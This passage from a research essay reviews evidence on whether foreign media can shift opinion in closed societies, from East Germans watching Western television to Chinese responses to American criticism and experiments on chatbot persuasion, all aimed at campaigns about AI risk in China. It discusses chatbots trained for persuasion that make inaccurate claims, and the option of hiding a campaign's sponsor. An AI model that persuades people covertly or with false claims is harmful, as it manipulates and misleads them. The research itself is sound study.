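The definition of a viewer makes little difference to the estimate. If only people who watched at least once a week count as viewers, the shares become 95 and 17 percent, the difference in exposure rises to 77 points, and the estimate falls to about 0.19.

The same figures also imply that young Dresdeners who never watched Western television felt about as attached to East Germany as young people elsewhere. Dresden's shortfall came from the third who managed to watch it anyway, and who scored roughly 0.4 points lower. Presumably these were the people keenest on the West, and selective exposure would explain why they were also the most critical of East Germany. Kern and Hainmueller's method assumes that other districts had just as many such critics among their viewers. It follows that the remaining viewers in those districts must have been unusually content,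 and the method attributes their contentment to Western television.

The assumption is plausible, but it might fail. Perhaps some Dresdeners became critical because they had to struggle for even a blurred picture of Western television, which the rest of the country got with an ordinary aerial. The comparison would then partly measure resentment at missing out, and would be weaker evidence of what would have happened if nobody in East Germany had received Western television.

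### Entertainment and contentment

Kern and Hainmueller considered two reasons why Western television might have made people more supportive of the regime. West German programmes showed unemployment, crime and drug abuse, so viewers may have come to find capitalism less attractive. Or people may just have enjoyed the programmes. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas and clubs, and its own television was dull. Buhl describes broadcasts that spent minutes reciting the names and titles of visiting foreign delegates.

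The survey asked around 1,150 of the respondents about their satisfaction with leisure options and their attachment to West Germany. Western television raised satisfaction with leisure options by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. It lowered attachment to West Germany by less than 0.2 points, an estimate uncertain enough to be due to chance. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that entertainment was the main reason. They describe viewers in general as "more satisfied with life in East Germany", but their closest measures were satisfaction with leisure and attachment to the country, neither of which is quite the same as satisfaction with life.

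Other evidence also suggests that entertainment drew East German viewers. East Germans told researchers that they wanted more entertainment and less politics on their own television. In Hesse's refugee survey, as Buhl reports it, 40 percent of the women and 21 percent of the men had regularly watched *Dallas*, an American soap opera about a rich oil family. However, 65 percent had regularly watched the main West German evening news. Even if refugees cared more about politics than most East Germans, East Germans did not watch West German television only for entertainment.

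Kern and Hainmueller made a stronger claim in a 2007 working paper, calling television's role in passing on suppressed political information "insignificant". By 2009 they acknowledged that the news may well have undermined support for the regime. Their positive estimate shows only the net effect on that support, combining any loss from the news with any gain from the entertainment.

They also looked at applications to emigrate. East Germans had no legal right to leave, and people who applied could lose their jobs and passports or face prosecution. An application was therefore much stronger evidence of discontent than a survey answer, which might reflect caution in front of a pollster. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, against an average of 7.45 across the eight districts. A map drawn up by the postal authorities showed which counties within the district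 could get some Western television. Between 1985 and 1988, counties with no reception averaged 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents a year, compared with 2.82 in counties with full or partial reception.

The differences are large, but the second comparison covers only 16 counties and does not adjust for other differences between them. East Berlin had excellent reception but the second-highest application rate of the eight districts, at 11.8 per 1,000, so television was clearly not the only factor. People might have stayed because their evenings were pleasant or because they had seen West German unemployment on the news, and the data fit either explanation.

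East German officials became more tolerant of Western television. In 1961 communist youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials that pointed west. By the 1980s, 85 to 90 percent of East Germans regularly watched Western channels, and state housing companies sometimes paid for shared aerials that carried them. When the postal authorities ordered residents of the town of Weissenberg to remove an illegal satellite dish they had put up, the mayor and local party officials objected that the townspeople had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. In August 1988 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, legalised almost all private dishes.

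Kern and Hainmueller read this as proof that the leadership had come to see Western television as useful, but that may credit the leadership with too much foresight. Local officials who wanted to keep their dish had good reason to exaggerate its benefits. The postal authorities also reported constant disputes with residents, and in one case local party officials warned of serious confrontations with thousands of people. The leadership may have given in to an angry public without believing that Western television kept people loyal, although the result was the same.

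### Protest in 1989

Even if Western television calmed East Germans in 1988, it might have encouraged them to protest a year later. East German media at first ignored the protests of autumn 1989 and then dismissed them as the work of a few thugs. West German news showed how large the protests were, so people who would protest only alongside thousands of others could learn that thousands were already marching.

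In 2011, the political scientist Holger Kern, one of the two researchers behind the Dresden study, tested whether Western television helped protest spread in East Germany. He matched each county without Western television to similar counties with it and compared the spread of protest in the two groups. The difference was not statistically significant. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) summarises the work.

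Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Kern repeated the exercise with better data in *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (Good Authority, 2015). They gathered 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, mainly from police and secret police records, which are less likely than newspapers to miss protests in small towns. They estimated the signal strength in each county with a computer model of the terrain and transmitters. After adjusting for more than 20 other characteristics, they found that counties with and without reception were about equally likely to have protests. This was true both before and after the Wall opened, and it held when they looked only at each county's first protest and when they accounted for protest spreading between counties.

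In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff found no evidence that foreign radio spread the protests in the East German revolt of June 1953. They compared towns with stronger and weaker signals from RIAS, an American-run station in West Berlin. Observers on both sides of the Iron Curtain had attributed the revolt to the station, but the three researchers think social ties are a more likely explanation.

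Null results like these can mean that there was no effect or that the study was too imprecise to detect one. Suppose a study estimates that counties with reception had 5 percent fewer protests, with a margin of error of 30 percentage points either way. That would rule out television having doubled the number of protests, but not an increase of a fifth, which would have mattered a good deal in October 1989. East Germany had only 217 counties, and most of them had reception, so the margin of error cannot be very small.

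According to Buhl, people in areas without Western television relied heavily on Western radio, and news also spread at work and among friends. If Dresdeners heard about Leipzig from the radio or a relative, comparing them with viewers elsewhere would show no difference even if Western reporting as a whole had been decisive. The comparison does show that seeing the pictures at home added little to hearing the news some other way.

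A comparison between counties also cannot detect anything that affected the whole country at once. Western coverage of East Germans escaping through Hungary may have frightened the leadership in Berlin, and the camera lights at Bornholmer Street may have persuaded the guards to step aside. Both would have helped people in Dresden as much as people elsewhere. Grdešić, in *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990*, looked at changes over time instead and found that West German coverage of protests was associated with more protest in the revolution's first phase. This method can detect national effects, but its correlations are more likely to be misleading, because whatever brings people onto the streets in a fast-moving crisis also brings more reporters.

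The null result contradicts the claim that television told people when and where to protest. It also counts against the view that Western television made viewers more loyal in any lasting way, because places with good reception would then have protested less. The extra contentment of the winter of 1988 apparently kept few people from protesting the following autumn.

### When state news denied a crisis

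In the summer and autumn of 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left the country through Hungary and through West German embassies. Western viewers saw them climb the embassy fence in Prague, while East German news falsified the story.

In *Sometimes Less Is More*, Gläßel and Paula (2019) compared 17,551 ratings of East German state media, drawn from weekly surveys, with the daily content of West German news. They also compared respondents who could receive Western television with those who could not. Those who could receive it strongly disapproved of state news when it censored events they could see on Western television.

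This design has an advantage over the Dresden survey because it uses changes over time as well as differences between places. If Dresdeners had always been less content or more trusting than other East Germans, that alone could not explain why the gap in ratings changed with the news.

However, the ratings cover only state news, and a person can despise the news and still feel attached to the country. Gläßel and Paula argue that the two attitudes are linked, because a government that loses its audience also loses its main means of persuading people. They add that this may be why modern governments such as China's censor more selectively than they could. The argument is reasonable, but the protest studies suggest that disgust with the news did not lead to more protest in the places where it was strongest.

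This is probably the most useful East German finding for AI. The Beijing experiment suggested that foreign reports of a censored AI accident would change more minds than general warnings. The East German ratings suggest that such reports could also make people distrust official assurances about AI, if they saw the foreign and official accounts at about the same time. Seeing both would be harder in China, where most people would need a VPN and a reason to use it, than it was in East Germany, where people only had to change the channel.

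### Votes after reunification

After 1990, all East Germans could watch the same channels. In *Media content's role in the making of a democrat*, Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2017) asked whether earlier differences in access to Western television still affected how people voted. They studied federal and state elections between 1990 and 1999 in Saxony, which includes Dresden. Western television had not reached 79 of the state's 426 municipalities.

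Places that had received Western television gave less support to parties the researchers classed as extremist. The far-right share was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points lower throughout the 1990s, against an average of 2.6 percent. The far-left share was 1.1 points lower in 1990 and 1.3 to 1.8 points lower in 1994, against an average of 12.3 percent, but the difference disappeared by the end of the decade. Turnout was 2.8 points higher in 1990, and that gap also faded.

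The results are less certain than the reported margins of error imply. Reception in this study varies only between counties, and Saxony had just 13. The researchers calculated the margins of error as if the 426 municipalities were largely separate pieces of evidence. Thirteen counties provide much less information, so some of the smaller effects could easily be chance.

The left-wing result still fits poorly with the view that Western television helped the regime. The main party in that group was the PDS, the successor to the party that had ruled East Germany. If viewers had become more loyal, one might expect them to have voted for the PDS more often in 1990, but they voted for it less. Perhaps they were content with East Germany while it lasted and abandoned it once they had a better alternative.

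In *Media's role in the making of a democrat*, Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2020) report survey evidence that East Germans with access to Western television were less loyal to the socialist regime. Kern and Hainmueller found the opposite. In an earlier 2017 version, Friehe and colleagues used the same 1988–89 survey as Kern and Hainmueller and found that young people without reception discussed politics less often with family, friends and colleagues. This seems inconsistent with the idea that television made viewers politically passive. The choice of questions and respondents may explain the disagreement over loyalty. Until it is settled, the claim that Western television raised support for the regime is much less secure than the claim that it failed to destroy it.

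### Whether Dresden was different

Almost all of this research depends on Dresden being an ordinary part of East Germany that happened to lie behind some hills.

Kern and Hainmueller compared the Dresden district with the other seven on 24 social and economic measures, from housing space to air pollution, and found nothing unusual. Its votes in the fairly free state elections of 1946 were also close to average. Friehe and colleagues looked at the earlier election of July 1932, in which the Nazi party won 39 percent of the vote around Dresden, 36 percent around Leipzig and 47 percent around Chemnitz.

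People could also have chosen where to live based on whether they could get Western television. Buhl reports that East Germans who had to change jobs tried to avoid the areas without it. But the state controlled jobs and housing, and East Germans moved to another county only about once in 64 years on average. If the keenest fans of the West did avoid Dresden, the district should have been more loyal than the rest, but Kern and Hainmueller found that it was less loyal.

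Distance from West Germany is harder to rule out as an explanation. Places farther away had weaker signals and presumably fewer visits from Western relatives. In Saxony, every municipality without reception lay within 50 kilometres of the Polish or Czech border, and none was within 50 kilometres of the old border with West Germany. After 1990, people near the old border could also commute to Western jobs, which might explain some of the difference in voting. Friehe and colleagues adjust for closeness to the borders, but only roughly.

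Kern and Hainmueller partly address the concern that their result is specific to Dresden. They compared Dresden with each of the other seven districts and got similar results every time, including for Cottbus, which lies just as far east. They also got similar results from a 1984 survey and from a comparison that replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a town on the northern edge of the country that also had almost no Western television. The Greifswald sample had only 167 people, but that comparison is the best evidence that the result is not just about Dresden.

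### Calm times, crises and long-run effects

Most of these findings are compatible because they concern different things at different times. For example, a young woman in Leipzig might have enjoyed her evenings in 1988 and felt fairly positive about her country. In September 1989 she might have been furious at the state news for lying about the refugees. In October she might have marched because her friends were going, as people in Dresden did. In 1990 she might have voted for a mainstream party whose leaders she had watched for years.

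If that is right, nobody can say in general whether foreign media strengthen or weaken a government. In calm times people notice the entertainment. In a crisis they want to know what is happening, and the same channel lets them catch the government lying. But the crisis itself arose because Hungary opened its border and the Soviet Union had stopped propping up its allies, not because of Western television. The later benefits for democracy likewise appeared only because something other than Western television had ended the dictatorship.

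Private attitudes seem to have changed more steadily. Friehe and colleagues list several other studies that use the same gap in reception. People with Western television had higher material ambitions and fewer children, and were more likely to believe that success comes from effort rather than luck. After reunification they bought more of the brands that had advertised heavily. The West German stations were not trying to lower the East German birth rate. The higher ambitions also seem inconsistent with the idea of a contented audience, unless people can want more and still be content.

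An opinion about AI may be closer to these private beliefs than to support for a government. People can worry about losing control of advanced AI without thinking less of their leaders, so the finding that Western television failed to weaken the regime does not rule out foreign media changing views about AI. A popular foreign drama series about an AI system that deceives its makers might change those views more than a news report would. That is a guess, since none of the East German studies looked at attitudes to a technology.

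### Which features matter elsewhere

East Germans could watch Western television in their own language. Buhl points out that no other people under communist rule could follow so much Western broadcasting in a widely understood language. By contrast, few people in China can comfortably follow an English-language discussion of AI safety. Translation helps, but readers can tell that a translated article is foreign, whereas East Germans watched presenters who sounded much like themselves. If television failed to turn East Germans against their government under these conditions, we should expect a foreign-language campaign to achieve even less.

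Entertainment mattered because East German television was so dull. China's domestic platforms already offer plenty of drama, sport and games. Foreign channels are therefore less likely to keep Chinese viewers contented, but viewers also lack the main reason to watch them, and those who never watch won't come across the news by accident. Kern and Hainmueller note that China's government has encouraged commercial and entertainment uses of the internet while strictly controlling political content.

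West German television also let East Germans compare their lives every evening with those in a richer country that they regarded as partly their own, and that already had what many of them wanted. There is no close equivalent for AI, because a Chinese viewer who looks to the United States for an example of restraint will mostly see companies racing to build more powerful systems. A government could more easily persuade people abroad to support limits on AI if it had adopted such limits itself.

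Like East Germany, North Korea has a much richer neighbour with the same language and far better television. But East Germans could legally watch West German television at home, whereas Buhl noted in 1990 that North Korean radios received only the government's stations.

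## The view that foreign messages are distrusted or cause resentment

Few foreign sources today are as familiar to their audience as West German television was to East Germans. When an American official criticises China, most Chinese listeners see the criticism as coming from a rival.

Some researchers therefore expect foreign messages to fail even when people receive and read them. Their argument has three premises:

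1. People give less weight to a message if they think the sender is a rival who gains by persuading them.
2. People draw part of their self-respect from their country, so criticism of the country feels like criticism of themselves, and they look for reasons to reject it.
3. A government that controls the domestic media can present the message as a hostile act, often before people have read it.

If all three hold, a foreign warning about AI would at best have little effect and at worst make people more supportive of their own country's AI programme.

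### Discounting, no effect and backlash

A foreign message can be discounted, have no effect, or cause a backlash, and people often confuse these outcomes. Suppose a warning from Chinese scientists adds 6 percentage points to the share of readers who worry about losing control of AI. If the same warning from American officials adds only 2 points, readers have discounted it because of its source, but it still persuades some of them. If the share stays the same, the warning has no effect. If the share falls by 3 points, there is a backlash.

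A sender whose message is merely discounted can make up for it by reaching more people, but wider reach makes a backlash worse. Researchers can detect discounting only by comparing responses to the same message from two senders, and backlash only by comparing people who received the message with people who received none.

Distrust alone does not explain a backlash. Someone who considers a source worthless should ignore its message and keep their old opinion. Their opinion should move away from the message's position only if they assume that what a foreign rival wants would harm them, or if hurt pride makes them think up counterarguments. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018) explains backlash mainly by hurt pride. It also acknowledges that such reversals are rare, and that researchers have found them mostly on subjects people already see as a contest between their side and another.

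### American criticism of China

In February 2016, Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users about women's rights, which people in China could discuss fairly freely. One randomly chosen group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised China's record and said the government must improve it. Another group read the same words from a spokeswoman for the African Union, and a control group read nothing.

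The American criticism caused a backlash. Agreement that women's rights in China were not good enough was about 6.6 percentage points lower than in the control group, and willingness to sign a petition for improvements was about 7.7 points lower. Criticism from the African Union, a neutral sender, had no detectable effect in either direction. In interviews with 100 people in parks and other public places, many said the United States only wanted to attack China. Interviewees often thought the African Union was sincere, but dismissed its comments because African countries had their own problems with women's rights.

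The message was two sentences long and contained no evidence, so there was little in it to persuade anyone. This made it a good test of resentment, but the result is weak evidence about what a well-argued foreign report might do.

People with more national pride reacted more strongly, as the argument predicts. At the end of the survey, Gruffydd-Jones added a sentence telling those who had read the criticism that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people. When they were then asked about women's rights again, the backlash had vanished. This may mean that people will tolerate criticism of their leaders if it doesn't blame the nation as a whole. But everyone in the American group read the extra sentence, so their annoyance may just have worn off by then.

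State media seem to pick out the criticism most likely to annoy people. Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011, and found 228 of them in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. After adjusting for how prominent each story was abroad, the newspaper was up to 118 percent more likely to report American criticism than criticism from other Western sources, and it barely reported any from elsewhere. After the violence in Urumqi in July 2009, Turkish ministers called the Chinese crackdown "genocide". Chinese state media left that out and attacked French and American news coverage instead. In the four weeks after a diplomatic or military incident with the United States, the *People's Daily* carried about five times as much American criticism as at other times.

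The newspaper reported general complaints far more often than specific ones. It carried only 0.4 percent of the criticism that revealed new details, such as the names of people tortured. Foreign criticism of AI could be filtered in the same way. An American speech calling Chinese AI a menace might reach hundreds of millions of people through state media, while a detailed foreign report of an accident at a Chinese laboratory would reach only people who looked for it, even though it would probably change more minds.

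### Obama and the Dalai Lama

*Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China*, also by Gruffydd-Jones, studies responses to a real event, rather than answers given a few minutes after reading a paragraph in a survey experiment. In July 2011, interviewers for the Asian Barometer, a regional opinion survey, were working across China when President Obama met the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader. The White House had announced the meeting only the day before. Chinese state media covered the meeting heavily and presented it as an American attack on China over human rights in Tibet.

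People interviewed in the five days after the meeting rated China as more democratic than people interviewed in the five days before. The scale ran from 1 to 10, and the analysis covered 1,212 people:

| National pride | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | 6.77 | 7.66 |
| Below average | 6.37 | 6.49 |
| Everyone | 6.63 | 7.20 |

Almost all of the change came from the more patriotic respondents. Support for democracy as a form of government also rose, from 81 to 89 percent, so people were not turning against the value the United States was promoting. They seem to have been insisting that China was already democratic.

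The two groups differed in age and interest in politics, so the study adjusted for this statistically. Attackers with knives and bombs struck the city of Hotan the day after the meeting, but newspapers did not report it until 19 July, after ratings had peaked. Respondents may also have felt they should sound loyal to the interviewer. However, they did not refuse questions more often and were just as willing to admit taking part in collective action, which is some evidence that fear did not drive their answers. The study also can't separate the effect of the meeting from the effect of how state media reported it. This hardly matters for a campaigner, because most people in China would hear of such a meeting only through state media.

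### People who would not have chosen to read it

In most of these experiments, the researcher decides who reads the criticism. Outside an experiment, people can ignore it, and this selective exposure could change the result. Gruffydd-Jones (2026) tested this in *Who Reads Criticism Matters* with 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021. Participants first said whether they would like to read an article on American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19, one on foreign students getting vaccinated in Guangzhou, or one on monster films. They then received the criticism or the film article at random, regardless of their choice.

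About a third chose to read the criticism. Of these, 62 percent had above-average nationalism, compared with 74 percent of the others. Reading the article had almost no effect on people who had chosen it. Among those who had not wanted to read it, satisfaction rose by 3 percentage points with the central government and by 4.8 points with local government, and belief that China is democratic rose by 5.2 points.

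So the backlash came from people who would normally have avoided the article. Gruffydd-Jones concludes that campaigners who fear a backlash should avoid publicising their criticism widely in the target country. By the same logic, a government that wants a backlash should publicise foreign criticism prominently. However, the control group had also seen the critical headline, so the study may have missed some effect on the people who chose the article.

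Even the people who reacted against the criticism did not change their minds about how well China had handled COVID-19. They also became 5 to 6 points more supportive of an independent inquiry into it, perhaps because they expected an inquiry to clear their government. Similarly, a foreign warning about AI could make readers more loyal while leaving them at least as worried about AI as before. If researchers measured only trust in the government, they would conclude that the warning had failed.

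### Facts without an accusation

Foreign information can also raise people's opinion of their own country without any resentment. Huang (2015), in *International Knowledge and Domestic Evaluations in a Changing Society*, found that Chinese citizens who overestimated living standards abroad thought worse of China and its government. Knowledge of foreign politics usually made no significant difference. (One of Huang's test questions was which country had passed a major health care reform in March 2010.)

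A later essay by the same political scientist, *From “the Moon Is Rounder Abroad” to “Bravo, My Country”* (Huang, 2021), reports a 2012 online experiment. Chinese internet users answered questions about social and economic conditions in rich countries, mainly the United States. Huang then gave a random group of them the correct answers to the questions they had got wrong, using official American and United Nations statistics. The correction raised evaluations of China by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 among people who had overestimated foreign prosperity. The scale combined ratings of China's current situation, future prospects and political system.

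People accepted the foreign information, and it made them more satisfied with China's authoritarian system. They had overestimated how good life was abroad, so China looked better once they knew the truth. A campaigner might mistake this increase in satisfaction for a backlash.

Huang and Yeh found something similar with foreign news in *Information from Abroad* (2019). They let people in China choose an article to read, then randomly selected only some of them to receive it. As Huang summarises the results, people who were more pro-Western and less happy with China were more likely to choose articles that praised foreign countries or criticised China. Reading these articles often raised their opinion of China, apparently because Western reporting on Western countries was less flattering than the stories circulating on the Chinese internet.

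In the Beijing experiment, by contrast, reading foreign news lowered trust in the government. The results most likely differ because the Beijing students read about events in China that censors had hidden, while Huang and Yeh's readers learned that life abroad had its problems too. Anyone planning to send foreign articles about AI should therefore consider what readers already believe. A reader in Shanghai who assumes that American companies have AI safely under control might finish an honest American article more worried about AI in general but also more confident in China's approach.

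Huang also tested information that Chinese readers would find unwelcome. In March 2020, more than 2,000 internet users estimated what share of people in various parts of the world viewed China positively. The median in Western Europe and North America was 35 percent, according to the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. About 83 percent of respondents guessed too high, and 54 percent guessed above 60 percent. Learning the correct answers to this and similar questions lowered respondents' evaluation of China by 5.6 points.

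Participants' evaluation did not rise, as it should have if all unwelcome news about the nation caused a backlash. This may be because Huang gave them poll results as corrections to a quiz, and no foreign official told them what China must do.

### Serbian radio and Russian television

A message can persuade people or put them off depending on how much they already like the sender. The clearest evidence comes from two natural experiments in more open countries, in which broadcasts meant for one country crossed the border into another.

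In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2014) studied Croatian villages near Serbia about a decade after the war between Croats and Serbs. Many Croats listened to Serbian public radio when they could receive it, mostly for its non-political programmes. The station was broadcasting for Serbs and carried nationalist content. Villages with reception gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalist parties and had more anti-Serb graffiti. In a laboratory experiment, hearing Serbian radio also made Croats more hostile to Serbs. This is evidence of how people react when they overhear a former enemy's propaganda, and a message written for Croats might have done better.

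Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, compared places in Ukraine that could and could not receive Russian analogue television before the 2014 elections. Reception increased the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates overall. The effect was largest among people who already leaned strongly towards Russia. Among people with strong pro-Western views, it was weaker and to some degree reversed.

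The same broadcast can move average opinion towards or away from the sender, depending on the mix of listeners. Suppose, for illustration, that it moves sympathetic listeners 5 points towards the sender and hostile listeners 3 points away. The average moves 1.8 points towards the sender if 60 percent of the audience is sympathetic, but 1.4 points away if only 20 percent is. A result from one region may therefore be of little use in predicting the effect in another.

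Foreign pressure has split opinion in Russia in a similar way. *Public Opinion and China's Strategic Communication* (Davies, Edney and Williams, 2025) reviews the political scientist Timothy Frye's survey experiments on Western sanctions. Russians who were sceptical of Vladimir Putin became less supportive of the government and of the policy that had led to the sanctions, while Putin's loyalists rallied against the countries imposing them. Sanctions hurt people in ways that a message does not, but the split suggests that prior loyalty affects how people respond to foreign pressure in a closed society too.

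### A chatbot with a Chinese label

If people discount messages from rivals, a chatbot from a rival country should persuade them less than one from their own. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested this in April 2026 with 403 American adults. About half the participants read that they would talk to DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and the others read that they would talk to ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese company. Both chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-4o, an American model. Over three rounds, it argued against each person's view on whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or on whether social media makes people stupid.

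Before the conversation began, participants were less inclined to believe that the model labelled Chinese was honest and cared about its users, by 0.26 standard deviations, though they thought it just as competent. But the label made no significant difference to how far they changed their minds. The average participant moved towards the chatbot's position, from 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100, or 0.59 standard deviations. Only 10 of the 1,209 replies that participants typed insulted the chatbot or its origin.

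Liu and colleagues ran an equivalence test to check whether their study was simply too small to detect a difference between the labels. In this kind of test, researchers choose the smallest gap they would care about and check whether the data rule out a gap that large or larger in either direction. They chose 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest gap their sample could reliably detect, and ruled it out. That is about 5 points on the attitude scale, judging by the spread in how much people changed, or nearly half the average shift. The test alone doesn't exclude a smaller penalty for the Chinese label, but the transcripts make one less likely. Another AI model rated how far each person's written position had moved, and the gap between labels was almost exactly zero.

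The researchers excluded 40 people who could not recall the chatbot's name or country, so everyone who remained had noticed the label. This left 181 people in the American group and 222 in the Chinese group. If the groups started out equal in size, nearly all the excluded people came from the American group, and the two groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

The result counts against the first premise, at least in its simple form, because people distrusted the source and still accepted its arguments. But it is much weaker evidence of how a censored public would respond to a foreign government. The label named a private company and praised Chinese innovation, which is a very mild reminder of a rival country. Neither topic concerned China, and the chatbot did not criticise the United States. The participants faced no risk for agreeing with a foreign chatbot, and no official had told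 them that it was part of a hostile campaign.

Davies and colleagues found a backlash in Britain under conditions closer to those the pessimists have in mind. They showed a nationally representative sample real arguments from Chinese state media for letting a Chinese company build nuclear power stations in Britain. Both the threatening arguments and the gentler ones turned people against the project, especially those who already saw China as a security threat. People in Britain can read what they like, so censorship did not cause this reaction. The most obvious difference from the chatbot study is that the Chinese government plainly stood to gain. The British participants also read a short text instead of having a conversation, which may matter too, since chatbots are often persuasive in other experiments.

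### Where distrust should matter most

Distrust of the source should weaken a message most when the message touches national pride. Readers who are proud of China's technology have a reason to defend the country when told that "Chinese laboratories are reckless." They could accept that "nobody yet knows how to control very advanced AI" without conceding anything about China, because that claim applies equally to American laboratories. However, no experiment has compared two such messages.

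People distrust a foreign message more when they know a government sponsors it, because they can suspect that government's motives. If an American official urges China to slow down its AI development, a Chinese listener can reasonably wonder whether the United States just wants to stay ahead. A scientist who makes the same argument about companies in every country is harder to dismiss, but the African Union result suggests that a neutral messenger may not help much. Hiding the sponsor might avoid suspicion for a while, but if the target country's government exposed the campaign, it would have proof of the foreign plot it had been warning about.

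Official counter-messages probably matter most in a closed society, where the government can repeat them daily and punish people who dispute them. Domestic leaders can also help a foreign sender by agreeing with the message. Gruffydd-Jones cites a study by Nikolay Marinov in Turkey, where foreign criticism of the country's democracy lowered people's opinion of their freedoms only when politicians from their own party endorsed the criticism. Unlike China, Turkey had competing parties that could disagree in public. The effect of a foreign warning about AI in China would therefore depend heavily on whether officials and state media treated the danger as real or dismissed the warning as an attempt to hold the country back.

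## The view that conversational AI makes foreign persuasion stronger

People who hold the newest of the four views think conversation explains why the British participants rejected Chinese state arguments while the Americans accepted arguments from a chatbot with a Chinese label. The British participants had read a short text, whereas the Americans had talked with the chatbot. Radio Londra broadcast the same words to every Italian and could not answer a listener who disagreed. A chatbot can reply to each person's objections in almost any language, at little cost per conversation, for as long as the person wants to talk.

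Discussing loss-of-control risk with thousands of people in China used to require fluent Mandarin speakers who knew the technical arguments and had the patience to repeat them. Chatbots can now hold these conversations, so the main challenge is reaching people, which is still hard because China blocks the best-known foreign chatbots.

A chatbot may also give different answers in different languages. Euronews (2026) describes a test by Policy Genome, which asked six chatbots seven questions tied to Russian propaganda, such as whether the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged. The language of the question affected how likely the answer was to contain disinformation or propaganda. Seven questions is a small sample, but a campaigner who has checked a chatbot only in English cannot assume it will make the same case in Russian.

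### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted an average of nine minutes and seven exchanges, although participants needed only two exchanges to get paid.

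Conversations with AI models changed people's opinions more than messages written by the same models. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by about 9. For the larger GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 points for a message and 10.5 for a conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

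Facts seem to explain much of the effect. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the person's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction to persuade. Giving the model information about the person added only about 0.4 points, so fears about messages tailored to each voter's profile look exaggerated, at least for these models.

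Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in effects across all the versions the researchers tested. But they randomly assigned the instructions and the models, not the number of claims, so something else that changed with the instructions could have contributed. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, with a wide uncertainty interval of 0.09 to 0.99.

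Training affected a model's persuasiveness more than size did. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. Training specifically for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51 percent, and made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

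A campaign group with a modest budget could therefore have a persuasive chatbot, but so could the government it hopes to bypass. That government can also give the whole population access to its chatbot, which a foreign group cannot do.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had another AI model check 466,769 of the claims the models made, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive versions were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

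The researchers also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings. Opinion would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who started out opposed. Each conversation would contain about 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average version they tested made about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

The false claims do not seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a careful sender could remove many of the errors without losing much persuasive effect, but the study did not test this.

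Accuracy matters more for a foreign sender than for a domestic one. If a foreign chatbot invented an accident at a Chinese AI laboratory, state media could easily disprove the story and use it to discredit the source's true warnings. A chatbot that makes several errors in each of 10,000 conversations would give state media many errors to use this way.

### Elections in three countries

In the same month, Nature published experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, a larger effect than political advertising usually has.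 About a third of the effect remained a month later.

The effects were larger among people who initially opposed the candidate, but still modest in the United States. In Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, co-author Gabriela Czarnek says that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives the second figure as 1.51 points.

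The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large, at about 10 points according to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The samples were 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and the chatbots argued for the leading candidates in each country's 2025 election. Facts again mattered a lot. When the researchers stopped the model from using them, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland.

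The American effects may have been smaller because most voters already knew Trump well by late 2024. Vargiu and Nai mention a further experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effect also reached double digits. Loss-of-control risk is probably more like the ballot proposal, since many people have never thought about it in detail. Their first opinions would therefore be easy to shift, but a domestic source could then shift them back just as easily.

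### Chatbots against expert debaters

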